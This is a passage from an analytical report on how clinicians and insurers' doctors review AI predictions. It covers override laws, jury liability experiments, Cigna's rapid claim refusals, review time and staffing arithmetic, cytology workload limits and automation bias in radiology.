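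The standard in section 101 is whether the override was appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional" at the time. This protects honest mistakes, as it must if reviewers are to speak up when they are only fairly sure. It also protects a reviewer who is sincerely and repeatedly wrong. A hospital that tried to reassign a reviewer who added more errors than they removed could face a claim under section 201. The hospital might win by showing that it acted because of patient outcomes rather than the reviewer's disagreement with the AI, but the two would be hard to separate in evidence.

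The ban on sharing override data has a similar trade-off. It would prevent a manager from circulating a ranking of who disagrees with the software most, which is roughly what managers would need to enforce a target like the one for nH Predict. But a hospital has to know whose overrides turn out right if it wants to find the reviewers who make care worse. The bill lets employers review the AI's performance and makes exceptions for informing the patient and for legal proceedings. The text doesn't make clear whether a confidential internal audit of one reviewer's overrides would count as "sharing". In a department of four radiologists, even group figures might identify people.

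The bill does not mention length-of-stay targets, which could also lead to disputes. An employer could say that it disciplined a worker for missing a productivity goal and that the AI had nothing to do with it. The worker would answer that the goal was itself the AI's prediction, and would probably have the better argument, since section 101 forbids substituting AI output for independent judgement.

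### California's AB 2575 and the veto

California came closer to a law when AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, passed both houses of the legislature in 2026. Its final version had two main parts, according to the text published by CalMatters.

The employment part would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's override of, or reliance on, an AI's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written procedures. To close an obvious loophole, the drafters specified that a written procedure telling staff to follow the AI would not count as a duty. The employment part might therefore have protected the nurse at UC Davis from discipline for the override itself, although her employer could still have questioned whether she met the standard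 of care. The protection probably would not have covered an insurer's staff who never treat patients.

The liability part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by injured patients. It would have stopped AI developers, and hospitals that selected or deployed their systems, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the output was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so decisive that it ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. Developers and hospitals could still have asked the court to divide the blame between themselves and the clinician, and shown that they had taken precautions or given clear warnings.

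Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful death suit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer that can rely on such a clause has less reason to worry about whether doctors can catch the software's errors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, so the Alabama result may not be typical for long.

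In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, supported the bill by saying that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients. She said employers "want machines to overrule us, and they want us to stay quiet about it". The California Federation of Labor Unions added that hospital staff often don't know when AI is in use, what data it relies on or where it tends to fail. The unions also want to protect jobs, as the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said openly. Reding gave no figures for the daily catches, and measured catch rates are often below half. But a low catch rate doesn't weaken the case against retaliation, since the threat of discipline would presumably lower it further.

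Opponents of AB 2575 who registered with a legislative committee included the California Hospital Association, Kaiser Permanente, the state's health plans, its chamber of commerce and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group. Their positions elsewhere make their interests fairly clear. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI because its inner workings are too opaque for hospitals to find the flaws, but the bill would have applied its liability rule to hospitals as well. AdvaMed has urged the Food and Drug Administration not to impose monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk.

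The California Medical Association and the state's radiologists and pathologists also opposed the bill at that stage, probably in part because many doctors run practices. Earlier versions required hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to tell staff on request which AI systems they used, how each one produced its output, what its limitations were and how well it performed. A doctor who owned a practice could have faced the medical board for failing to do so.

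Lawmakers removed these information duties before the final vote. They also dropped a rule barring employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgement, and a statement that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer chose. The information duties were the most relevant to a reviewer's ability to overrule the AI in practice, because a nurse who doesn't know that a priority score comes from an AI has no reason to question it as an AI prediction.

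Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the retaliation rules would make the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, decide clinical questions beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the part of the bill on liability.

Lawmakers had tried to meet this objection. Under the bill, the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker met the standard of care, and a finding of retaliation does not settle a malpractice case. In practice, the Commissioner could hardly avoid the question of care. Suppose a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alarm and the hospital fires her, saying she neglected the patient. To decide whether the hospital punished her "solely" for the override, the Commissioner has to judge whether the charge of neglect is credible, which requires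 some view of what a competent nurse would have done. Newsom's objection therefore has some force, but it concerns who should hear the complaint. Lawmakers could answer it by having a clinical board advise the Commissioner, and still keep the ban on retaliation.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgement when AI informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licensed professionals. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts AB 1979's supporters among the day's winners, since unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. But National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That is an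 exaggeration, since a veto leaves existing law unchanged, but AB 1979 provides no specific remedy for clinicians who are punished for using their independent judgement.

| Bill | Status | Permission to override | Practical means | Protection from the employer | Blame in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | Sent to a Senate committee, October 2025 | Yes, including insurers' reviewers | Override must be "timely"; training | Ban on punishment, fines, right to sue | Not addressed |
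| AB 2575 | Vetoed, 30 September 2026 | Policy that workers are free to use their judgement | Information duties removed before the final vote | Ban on retaliation, enforced by the Labor Commissioner | Failure to override no longer a complete defence for developers and deployers |
| AB 1979 | Signed, 30 September 2026 | Facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve judgement | Not specified | None specific to overrides | Not addressed |

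### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overruled an AI

Besides pressure from employers, American doctors have to consider how an override would look to a jury if the AI turned out to be right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case the radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other the radiologist had overlooked lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants decided whether the radiologist was liable.

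The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Some read nothing about it. Others read that an AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing, and others that the AI had flagged the abnormality but the radiologist had disagreed. Two more groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table combines the results reported by Brown University and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

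| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also found nothing, and participants learned its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was 22.9 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 15.2 points higher for the lung cancer when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when it had found nothing. The increases were 16.6 and 13.5 points compared with cases in which the radiologist had no AI. This second comparison is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to introduce AI, as Bernstein also concluded. Having a correct AI could leave a radiologist who misses an abnormality worse off than having none.

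Agreeing with the AI did little to protect radiologists from blame. Participants were slightly less likely to blame a radiologist if the AI had also missed the abnormality, but the differences from the groups without AI were not statistically significant.

Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologists. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from 50.0% to 34.0% when they learned the AI's false omission rate (the proportion of its negative results that are wrong). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports more generally that fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

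That explanation fits a radiologist who dismissed an AI alarm better than it fits the 50.0% and 34.0% figures, which come from cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed. If the AI rarely misses a bleed, jurors may have concluded that this bleed was unusually hard to see. In either case, the radiologist's lawyer needs reliable error rates to show the jury, and those usually have to come from the vendor or the hospital's own monitoring.

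The participants had far less information than real jurors, who hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before they reach a jury. The percentages therefore don't show a doctor's real chance of losing. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned participants at random and the cases differed only in what the AI had done. Real precedents are scarce, so for now lawyers who advise hospitals have little other evidence.

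The experiment also didn't cover doctors who follow a false alarm, which is where most of the incentive to agree with the AI arises. In the NHS arbitration study, pairs of readers dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false recalls and 93 correct ones. If American radiologists had made the same decisions, each of the 93 could have led to a lawsuit in which the patient's lawyer showed the jury the AI's mark. The 2,307 healthy women would not have known that the radiologists had spared them further tests. A radiologist who wanted to be safe from lawsuits would recall all 2,400 women, which would help the 93 but make the review of AI alarms pointless. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

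### Would a liability shield make overriding easier?

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Under its policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a specific AI product should be responsible for any harm it causes, and AI companies should have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

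Bettelheim, however, cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than the vendor, the health system or the regulator, because physicians appear to control the technology. The AMA has a good argument when physicians lack that control, for example when they cannot see laboratory results that an AI failed to take into account. But it also has an obvious interest in lower liability for its members.

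The shield might not cover a reviewer's decision to override the AI. A doctor who accepts a wrong AI prediction has a good claim to have used the product as intended. In Bernstein's experiment, however, the doctor overruled a correct prediction, so the AI did not injure the patient. A shield limited to harm from AI products would leave that doctor as exposed to liability as before. Following the AI would become legally safer but overriding it would not, which would give cautious doctors another reason to accept its predictions.

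This would not happen if the law treated both decisions alike. AB 2575's employment clause did so by protecting "override of, or reliance on" the output. Liability could similarly depend on whether the doctor considered the prediction and the other evidence with reasonable care, whichever way they decided. The disclosure the AMA demands would also help doctors who override, since the mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

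Moving liability to hospitals that require the use of AI would also give them a financial reason to let reviewers correct wrong predictions, because the hospitals would share the cost of those errors. At present, a hospital can buy the software, set the pace of work and leave much of the legal risk with the clinician who signs.

### Why overriding usually means more paperwork

Even a reviewer with a sympathetic employer and no fear of lawsuits may face a smaller, more frequent burden, which is the extra time it takes to overrule the AI. Many systems let reviewers accept a prediction with one click but prompt them for a reason when they reject it. Suppose a reviewer sees 60 predictions in a shift and believes that six are wrong. If each override takes two minutes of typing, correcting all six takes 12 minutes, while accepting them takes almost no time. If the hospital counts only completed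 cases, the reviewer who corrects the AI also looks slower than one who doesn't.

The paperwork can also prevent some wrong overrides, because it should mainly deter reviewers who feel unsure. But the form becomes more of a burden as workload rises. At the end of a long shift, a reviewer may skip it even for an error they are sure about, so a hospital should not rely on an inconvenient form to filter out bad overrides.

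Abolishing the record would be worse. Without it, neither the hospital nor an inspector can check the review, and the vendor does not learn where its software fails. The reviewer needs the record too. If a dismissed finding later turns out to have been cancer, the file will contain the AI's mark and the radiologist's rejection. A short note such as "unchanged since 2023, typical of a benign cyst" at least shows a court that the radiologist looked at the finding and had a reason.

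Software can store most of what an auditor needs without the reviewer typing anything: the AI's prediction, the final decision, who made it and when. A reviewer who overrides the AI could then choose a reason from a short list and write free text only when dismissing a prediction that would be dangerous to ignore. To bring the effort of accepting slightly closer to that of overriding, the hospital could ask for the same brief reason for a random sample of acceptances. This would also give the hospital evidence of why reviewers agreed with the AI, which it rarely has.

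Reviewers will write honest override notes only if they know who can read them. Under the Right to Override Act, managers could not circulate an individual's override data, but a court in a malpractice case could still obtain them. A nurse who suspects her manager counts her overrides may click "accept" and correct the problem informally at the bedside. The patient may be just as safe that day, but the hospital's records will list the prediction as correct, and the next nurse will get the same wrong alert.

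## How much time does a real review take?

A reviewer who can override an AI prediction still needs time to check whether it is wrong. The law rarely specifies how much time, so the best evidence comes from the few cases where someone timed the reviewers.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for the review that many states require. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that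 50 claims took ten seconds.

The figures are roughly consistent. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, shared among several doctors over two months. An internal scorecard showed that one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that time, which at the same rate would take about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. At one minute per claim, she would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

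Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx is simple software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. In a longer reply, Cigna said it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims involved, and reviews claims only after treatment, so no patient goes without care. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that a doctor individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor mentioned the same batch size. Cigna did not give its own figure for review time in the longer reply.

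Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would catch no more errors if a more advanced system had proposed them. The errors can also be hard for patients to undo. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He won only after an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

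The report led to inquiries by a committee of the House of Representatives and by state and federal regulators, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients sued in July 2023, and a federal judge discussed the 1.2 seconds in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Cigna argued that its medical directors made the decisions, as its plan documents required. The judge answered that the plan's wording requires a medical director to make the decision, not just push a button after an algorithm has made it. He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The pace supported his finding that the complaint described a breach of Californian law, but he based that finding mainly on the patients' allegation that the algorithm, not a licensed professional,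 had refused the requests.

The ruling is preliminary. At that stage a court generally has to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and nobody has yet proved the 1.2 seconds in court. Cigna also produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs could not rebut it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge gave the plaintiffs until late April 2025 to amend their complaint.

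Timestamps can show that a doctor did not read a file, as when a review lasted 1.2 seconds, but they can't show that the doctor read it carefully. During a ten-minute review, the doctor may have been away from the screen.

### Sixty simulated patients and a doctor who signs off

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025), shows how long doctors take when they do read the file. It tested g-AMIE, a system that questions patients by text chat but must not give them a diagnosis or individual advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads this material next to the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

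Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a primary care doctor with only a few years of independent practice, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the results without knowing whether an AI or a person had taken the history. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent doctors then rated both the original notes and the versions the reviewers had edited.

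Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60% of the time doctors needed for a full consultation by text in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

| Who took the history | Top diagnosis correct (scored by software) | Message accepted, with or without edits | Edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
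| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |

The doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). On this measure, the diagnoses would have been better overall if the doctors had signed without changing anything. The formula for net error suggests that a reviewer has less to gain from changing an AI's answer when the AI is usually right. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, since a very good set of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better.

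The doctors' edits did improve the plans for follow-up, although they tended to worsen the choice of tests. The doctors also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. One such mistake could have mattered, because the AI overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

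The researchers interviewed seven of the reviewing doctors and had them fill in a questionnaire on mental effort. Although reviews took only 60% of the usual time, reading and editing the notes took considerable effort, which Vedadi and colleagues attribute partly to the length of the AI's notes. The doctors were also writing for several readers: the patient, the next clinician and billing staff. Many of their edits just shortened the text, for example by deleting the AI's reasons for its diagnoses. If a hospital schedules reviews back to back because each is shorter than a consultation, its doctors might tire sooner than it expects.

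Vedadi and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The time comparison uses a different study. The doctors had no training in this kind of review and could not contact the patient directly to clear up a doubt. The raters and doctors may have disagreed about what a note is for. The raters judged that the doctors had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The clinicians in the comparison groups were unfamiliar with the task, so the table is not a fair test of their ability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

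Review in a live service has a tighter deadline. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot run by the health company Alan. Users can choose it for many complaints, but not for high-risk ones. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the practitioner reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary. This protects the patient more than a single signature at the end, but it requires a doctor to be available during every conversation, which g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to avoid.

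### The legal limit of 100 slides a day

Legal limits on the pace of cervical screening long predate current AI systems. US federal rules allow cytotechnologists, the laboratory staff who search smears for abnormal cells, to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which is an average of 4.8 minutes per slide at the maximum pace. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each technologist and reassess it every six months, according to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target.

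The number 100 is a judgement based on expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, an FDA presentation by Gutierrez (2016). PathologyOutlines lists lower numbers for Canada (80 slides a day), Australia (70) and the UK (32). New York State has its own rule, which the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed to revise in August 2026. Its limit covers pathologists as well as technologists if they examine slides that nobody has evaluated before.

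Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use software that selects the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The most common system picks 22 fields of view for a technologist to examine. If none looks abnormal, the slide counts as negative and nobody has to look at the rest. If one does, the technologist examines the whole slide. In 2010 the FDA explained how to count these slides towards the limit.

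| What the technologist examines | Counts as | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A technologist who never looks beyond the selected fields may therefore examine 200 slides a day. If a share p of slides needs a full examination as well, the average slide counts as 0.5 + p, and the daily maximum is

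100 / (0.5 + p)

The maximum is about 143 slides at a full-examination rate of 20% and about 189 at 3%, the lowest published rate. The counting rule therefore lets technologists review more slides when they find fewer that need a full examination. This is fair if the slides they don't fully examine really are normal, but technologists who have stopped noticing subtle changes also get the higher limit.

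### What happened when technologists sped up

Reviewers generally miss more when they read faster. In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists made major errors far more often when they read CT scans at about twice their usual speed. The cervical screening experiments are more like reviewing AI predictions, because a machine pointed to the suspicious areas while the researchers varied the reviewers' pace.

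*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three technologists at an Indianapolis laboratory as they screened 9,667 smears over eight weeks. They first worked at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally aimed for about 15% above that. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
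|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides was not statistically significant, but the fall in abnormal findings was. That fall may be slightly overstated, since the three technologists' individual counts for the last phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. The rate of abnormal findings fell by 27% for the fastest technologist but by only 6% for the slowest. The study cannot establish a precise relation between speed and error because it had three participants, all from one laboratory, who went through the phases in the same order.

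In interviews afterwards, the technologists explained how they had saved the time. They had stopped glancing outside the selected fields and had begun to treat subtle changes as normal. They no longer showed difficult cases to colleagues because that took too long, and two used a timer to keep pace. Sometimes the technologists could not tell whether the yeast they had just seen was on the current slide or two slides back. They worked this way even though the researchers had stressed that the target was not a quota.

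They were also within the legal limit. Under the FDA's later counting rule, 118.5 slides with 20.1% examined in full count as about 83, well below the limit of 100. The limit is lower for shorter working days, but it would still have been about 84 for the 6.7 hours a day they spent screening.

Another team repeated the experiment with a different imaging system and three of its own technologists, and got similar results (Elsheikh, 2015). Elsheikh also describes a review of earlier studies that compared the most common imaging system with unaided screening. When technologists examined between 60 and 103 slides a day, counting every slide as one, the system helped them find more high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. Above 103 slides a day, it no longer did. A laboratory that used the system mainly to raise output could therefore lose the improvement in detection.

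The FDA had accepted the higher allowance on the basis of trials with a serious weakness. One technologist, reported as averaging 230 slides a day, screened for only 4.5 hours a day, and the researchers had scaled the figure up to eight hours. Nobody in the trial kept up that pace for a whole day. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day on the FDA's count, with at most seven hours of screening. It also recommends that technologists examine at least 15% of machine-screened slides in full, which partly counters the incentive in the counting rule.

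The limit has not stopped employers from pressing for speed. Elsheikh reports that some laboratories set individual "productivity expectations", which are usually considered legal because they do not require a minimum number of slides. Hologic (2021), which makes the most common system, describes the daily maximum in its device labelling as "only an upper limit". Cigna, which had no such limit, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

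### When most alerts are false

Unlike slides, which can wait, an alert on a hospital ward interrupts someone who is doing something else. Its value depends on how often it is right. If one alert in eight is true, a perfect reviewer would override 87.5% of alerts, so a high override rate doesn't show that staff are careless. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would also be right 87.5% of the time.

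Alert fatigue develops as a nurse spends a few minutes on each false alert and learns that she could have safely dismissed it. A wrongly dismissed alert may have no visible consequence until hours later, when another nurse is on duty. If a proper review takes six minutes and one alert in eight is true, she spends 48 minutes on reviews for each true alert she finds. If only one in 50 is true, she spends five hours. A nurse with other patients will reasonably start to spend less time on each alert, and the first check she skips is usually the one that would have revealed a true alert.

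Clinicians can also ignore drafts and recommendations. The health professionals in New York, for example, left most of their AI-drafted replies unused. Ignoring a poor draft does little harm because the clinician writes a reply anyway, but there is no such backup when a clinician dismisses a deterioration alert.

A hospital can often predict which errors hurried reviewers will make by checking which response takes the fewest clicks. If one click dismisses an alert, they will dismiss true ones, which raises the wrong-override rate. They will let errors through if one click accepts a draft or a refusal of payment, and this lowers the catch rate.

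Reviewers can sometimes find more patients when they get fewer alerts. Suppose a ward has four hours of review time per shift and gets 80 alerts, ten of them true. Reviewers can spend three minutes on each alert, and if they recognise 60% of the true ones, they find six patients. Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the alerts to 40 but misses one of the ten true ones. Reviewers then have six minutes per alert, and if they recognise 80% of the remaining true ones, they find about seven patients. These percentages are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own before changing the threshold.

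### How many reviewers a hospital would need

The number of reviewers on a shift follows from simple arithmetic:

reviewers needed = alerts per shift × minutes per review / minutes each reviewer has for reviewing

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI raises 80 alerts in each eight-hour shift. A reviewer can spend perhaps six of those hours (360 minutes) on reviews, because breaks, handovers and interruptions take up the rest. Covering one post around the clock means filling 1,095 shifts a year. An employee works roughly 220, so each post needs about five full-time employees.

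| Minutes per review | Review time per shift | Reviewers on each shift | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 minutes | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 8 hours | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 2.7 | 13.3 |

Half a minute is enough to read the alert and look at the latest vital signs. Six minutes might allow the reviewer to open the record, check the laboratory results and speak to the nurse at the bedside, but the hospital would have to pay about six more salaries. Many hospitals would presumably give the alerts to a nurse already on duty instead of hiring anyone. If that nurse can spare 40 minutes per shift, the hospital has in effect set the review time at 30 seconds per alert, even if its policy requires careful consideration.

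Averages also hide the delays, because alerts do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where alerts come at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a single reviewer gets to an alert is

wait = minutes per review × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Eighty alerts per shift are ten an hour. At three minutes per review the load is 50% and the average wait is three minutes. At four minutes the wait is eight minutes, and at five minutes it is 25. At six minutes the reviewer can never catch up. For a patient with suspected sepsis, a thorough review that starts 25 minutes late may be worse than a quick one. A hospital that wants both speed and care has to pay for reviewers who are idle part of the time, and those are the first posts a manager looking for savings will notice.

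The same calculation gives the review time needed to correct one error. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, one review in 40 corrects an error. At three minutes per review, each corrected error takes two hours of work. That is little time to spend on catching a missed cancer but a lot to spend on a typing mistake.

### Can a hospital save labour and still review everything?

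Laboratories and hospitals often buy AI because they are short of staff. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a paper on digital cervical screening, names workforce shortages, rising volumes and short deadlines as the reasons for change. If a person must still review every prediction, the saving is whatever remains after the review. As a share of the original working time, it is

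saving = 1 − review time − share of cases redone from scratch

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took 60% as long as a consultation. The doctors did not accept 6.7% of the messages, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the time saved would be 1 − 0.60 − 0.067, or about a third. That is a large saving for a busy practice, but well below what one might expect from a system that conducts the whole interview and writes the note.

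In cervical screening, the FDA's counting rule implies a saving of 0.5 − p compared with examining every slide in full, where p is the share of machine-screened slides that technologists examine in full. The saving is 47% if they examine 3% of those slides in full, 25% if they examine 25%, and zero if they examine 50%. The laboratory therefore saves less when technologists follow up the machine's suggestions more conscientiously.

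At Cigna, real review would have cost more than the refusals saved. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to PxDx and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. At $200 per review, the reviews would have cost almost $3.6 million. Cigna had previously paid for the test without looking at the file, and with real reviews it would have had no financial reason to stop paying. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

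Reviewers can most easily check an AI's answers fully and still save labour when the answers are much quicker to check than to produce. This is true of comparing a prescription with a protocol, but it was not true of checking the AI's reply about the child with ketoacidosis.

A newer system for cervical smears saves time on both handling and review. It photographs the slides, and AI picks out a gallery of cells for the technologist to view on a screen. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy and colleagues found that hands-on work took just over one hour, compared with more than five on the older imaging system. Handling glass slides less takes nothing away from the review, but the time spent looking at each smear also fell, from 138.0 seconds to 70.1. Agreement with the final diagnosis stayed similar, so the shorter look may well be enough when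 the gallery contains the right cells. But at 70 seconds each, a technologist could review about 410 smears in eight hours, twice the maximum that the FDA's counting rule allows for the older systems. A laboratory could use some of the four hours it saves on handling to look longer at each smear, though it would then need more staff than the vendor's figures suggest.

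## What must a reviewer know, and does training help?

More time helps only if the reviewer can recognise what is wrong with an AI prediction. This takes three kinds of competence. Clinical skill is the ability to do the task without AI, such as telling a harmless cyst from a cancer on a mammogram. System knowledge means knowing the limits and typical errors of a particular product, for example that it ignores earlier mammograms. Practised judgement is the ability to decide in each case whether to follow the AI, which reviewers presumably learn by making such decisions and finding out which were right. A reviewer can have either clinical skill or system knowledge without the other. For example, a radiologist with 20 years of experience may know nothing about software the hospital installed last week.

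### Do experienced clinicians resist wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on clinical skill and AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The very experienced radiologists among them had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

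| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would have seen little difference. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but they were wrong more often than right. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

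The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but not how often a real product would mislead them. As in other such experiments, errors were far more common than in clinical use, and no patient's care was at stake. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 80% is the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct. If they were less accurate without any advice, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by less than the table implies.

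Newer studies mostly find that clinical skill helps. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well either way (90.7% and 89.3%). The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so a resident who understood the description had a good chance of noticing the contradiction, but real errors can be much subtler.

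Several other experiments point the same way:

- In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, automation bias was strongest among medical students and disappeared among doctors with at least 11 years of experience.
- When the AI was wrong in the radiography study by Rainey and colleagues, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 points among all participants.
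- Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that trainees were never right when the AI was wrong, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. Only two of the cases had wrong AI suggestions, so these figures rest on a handful of answers.

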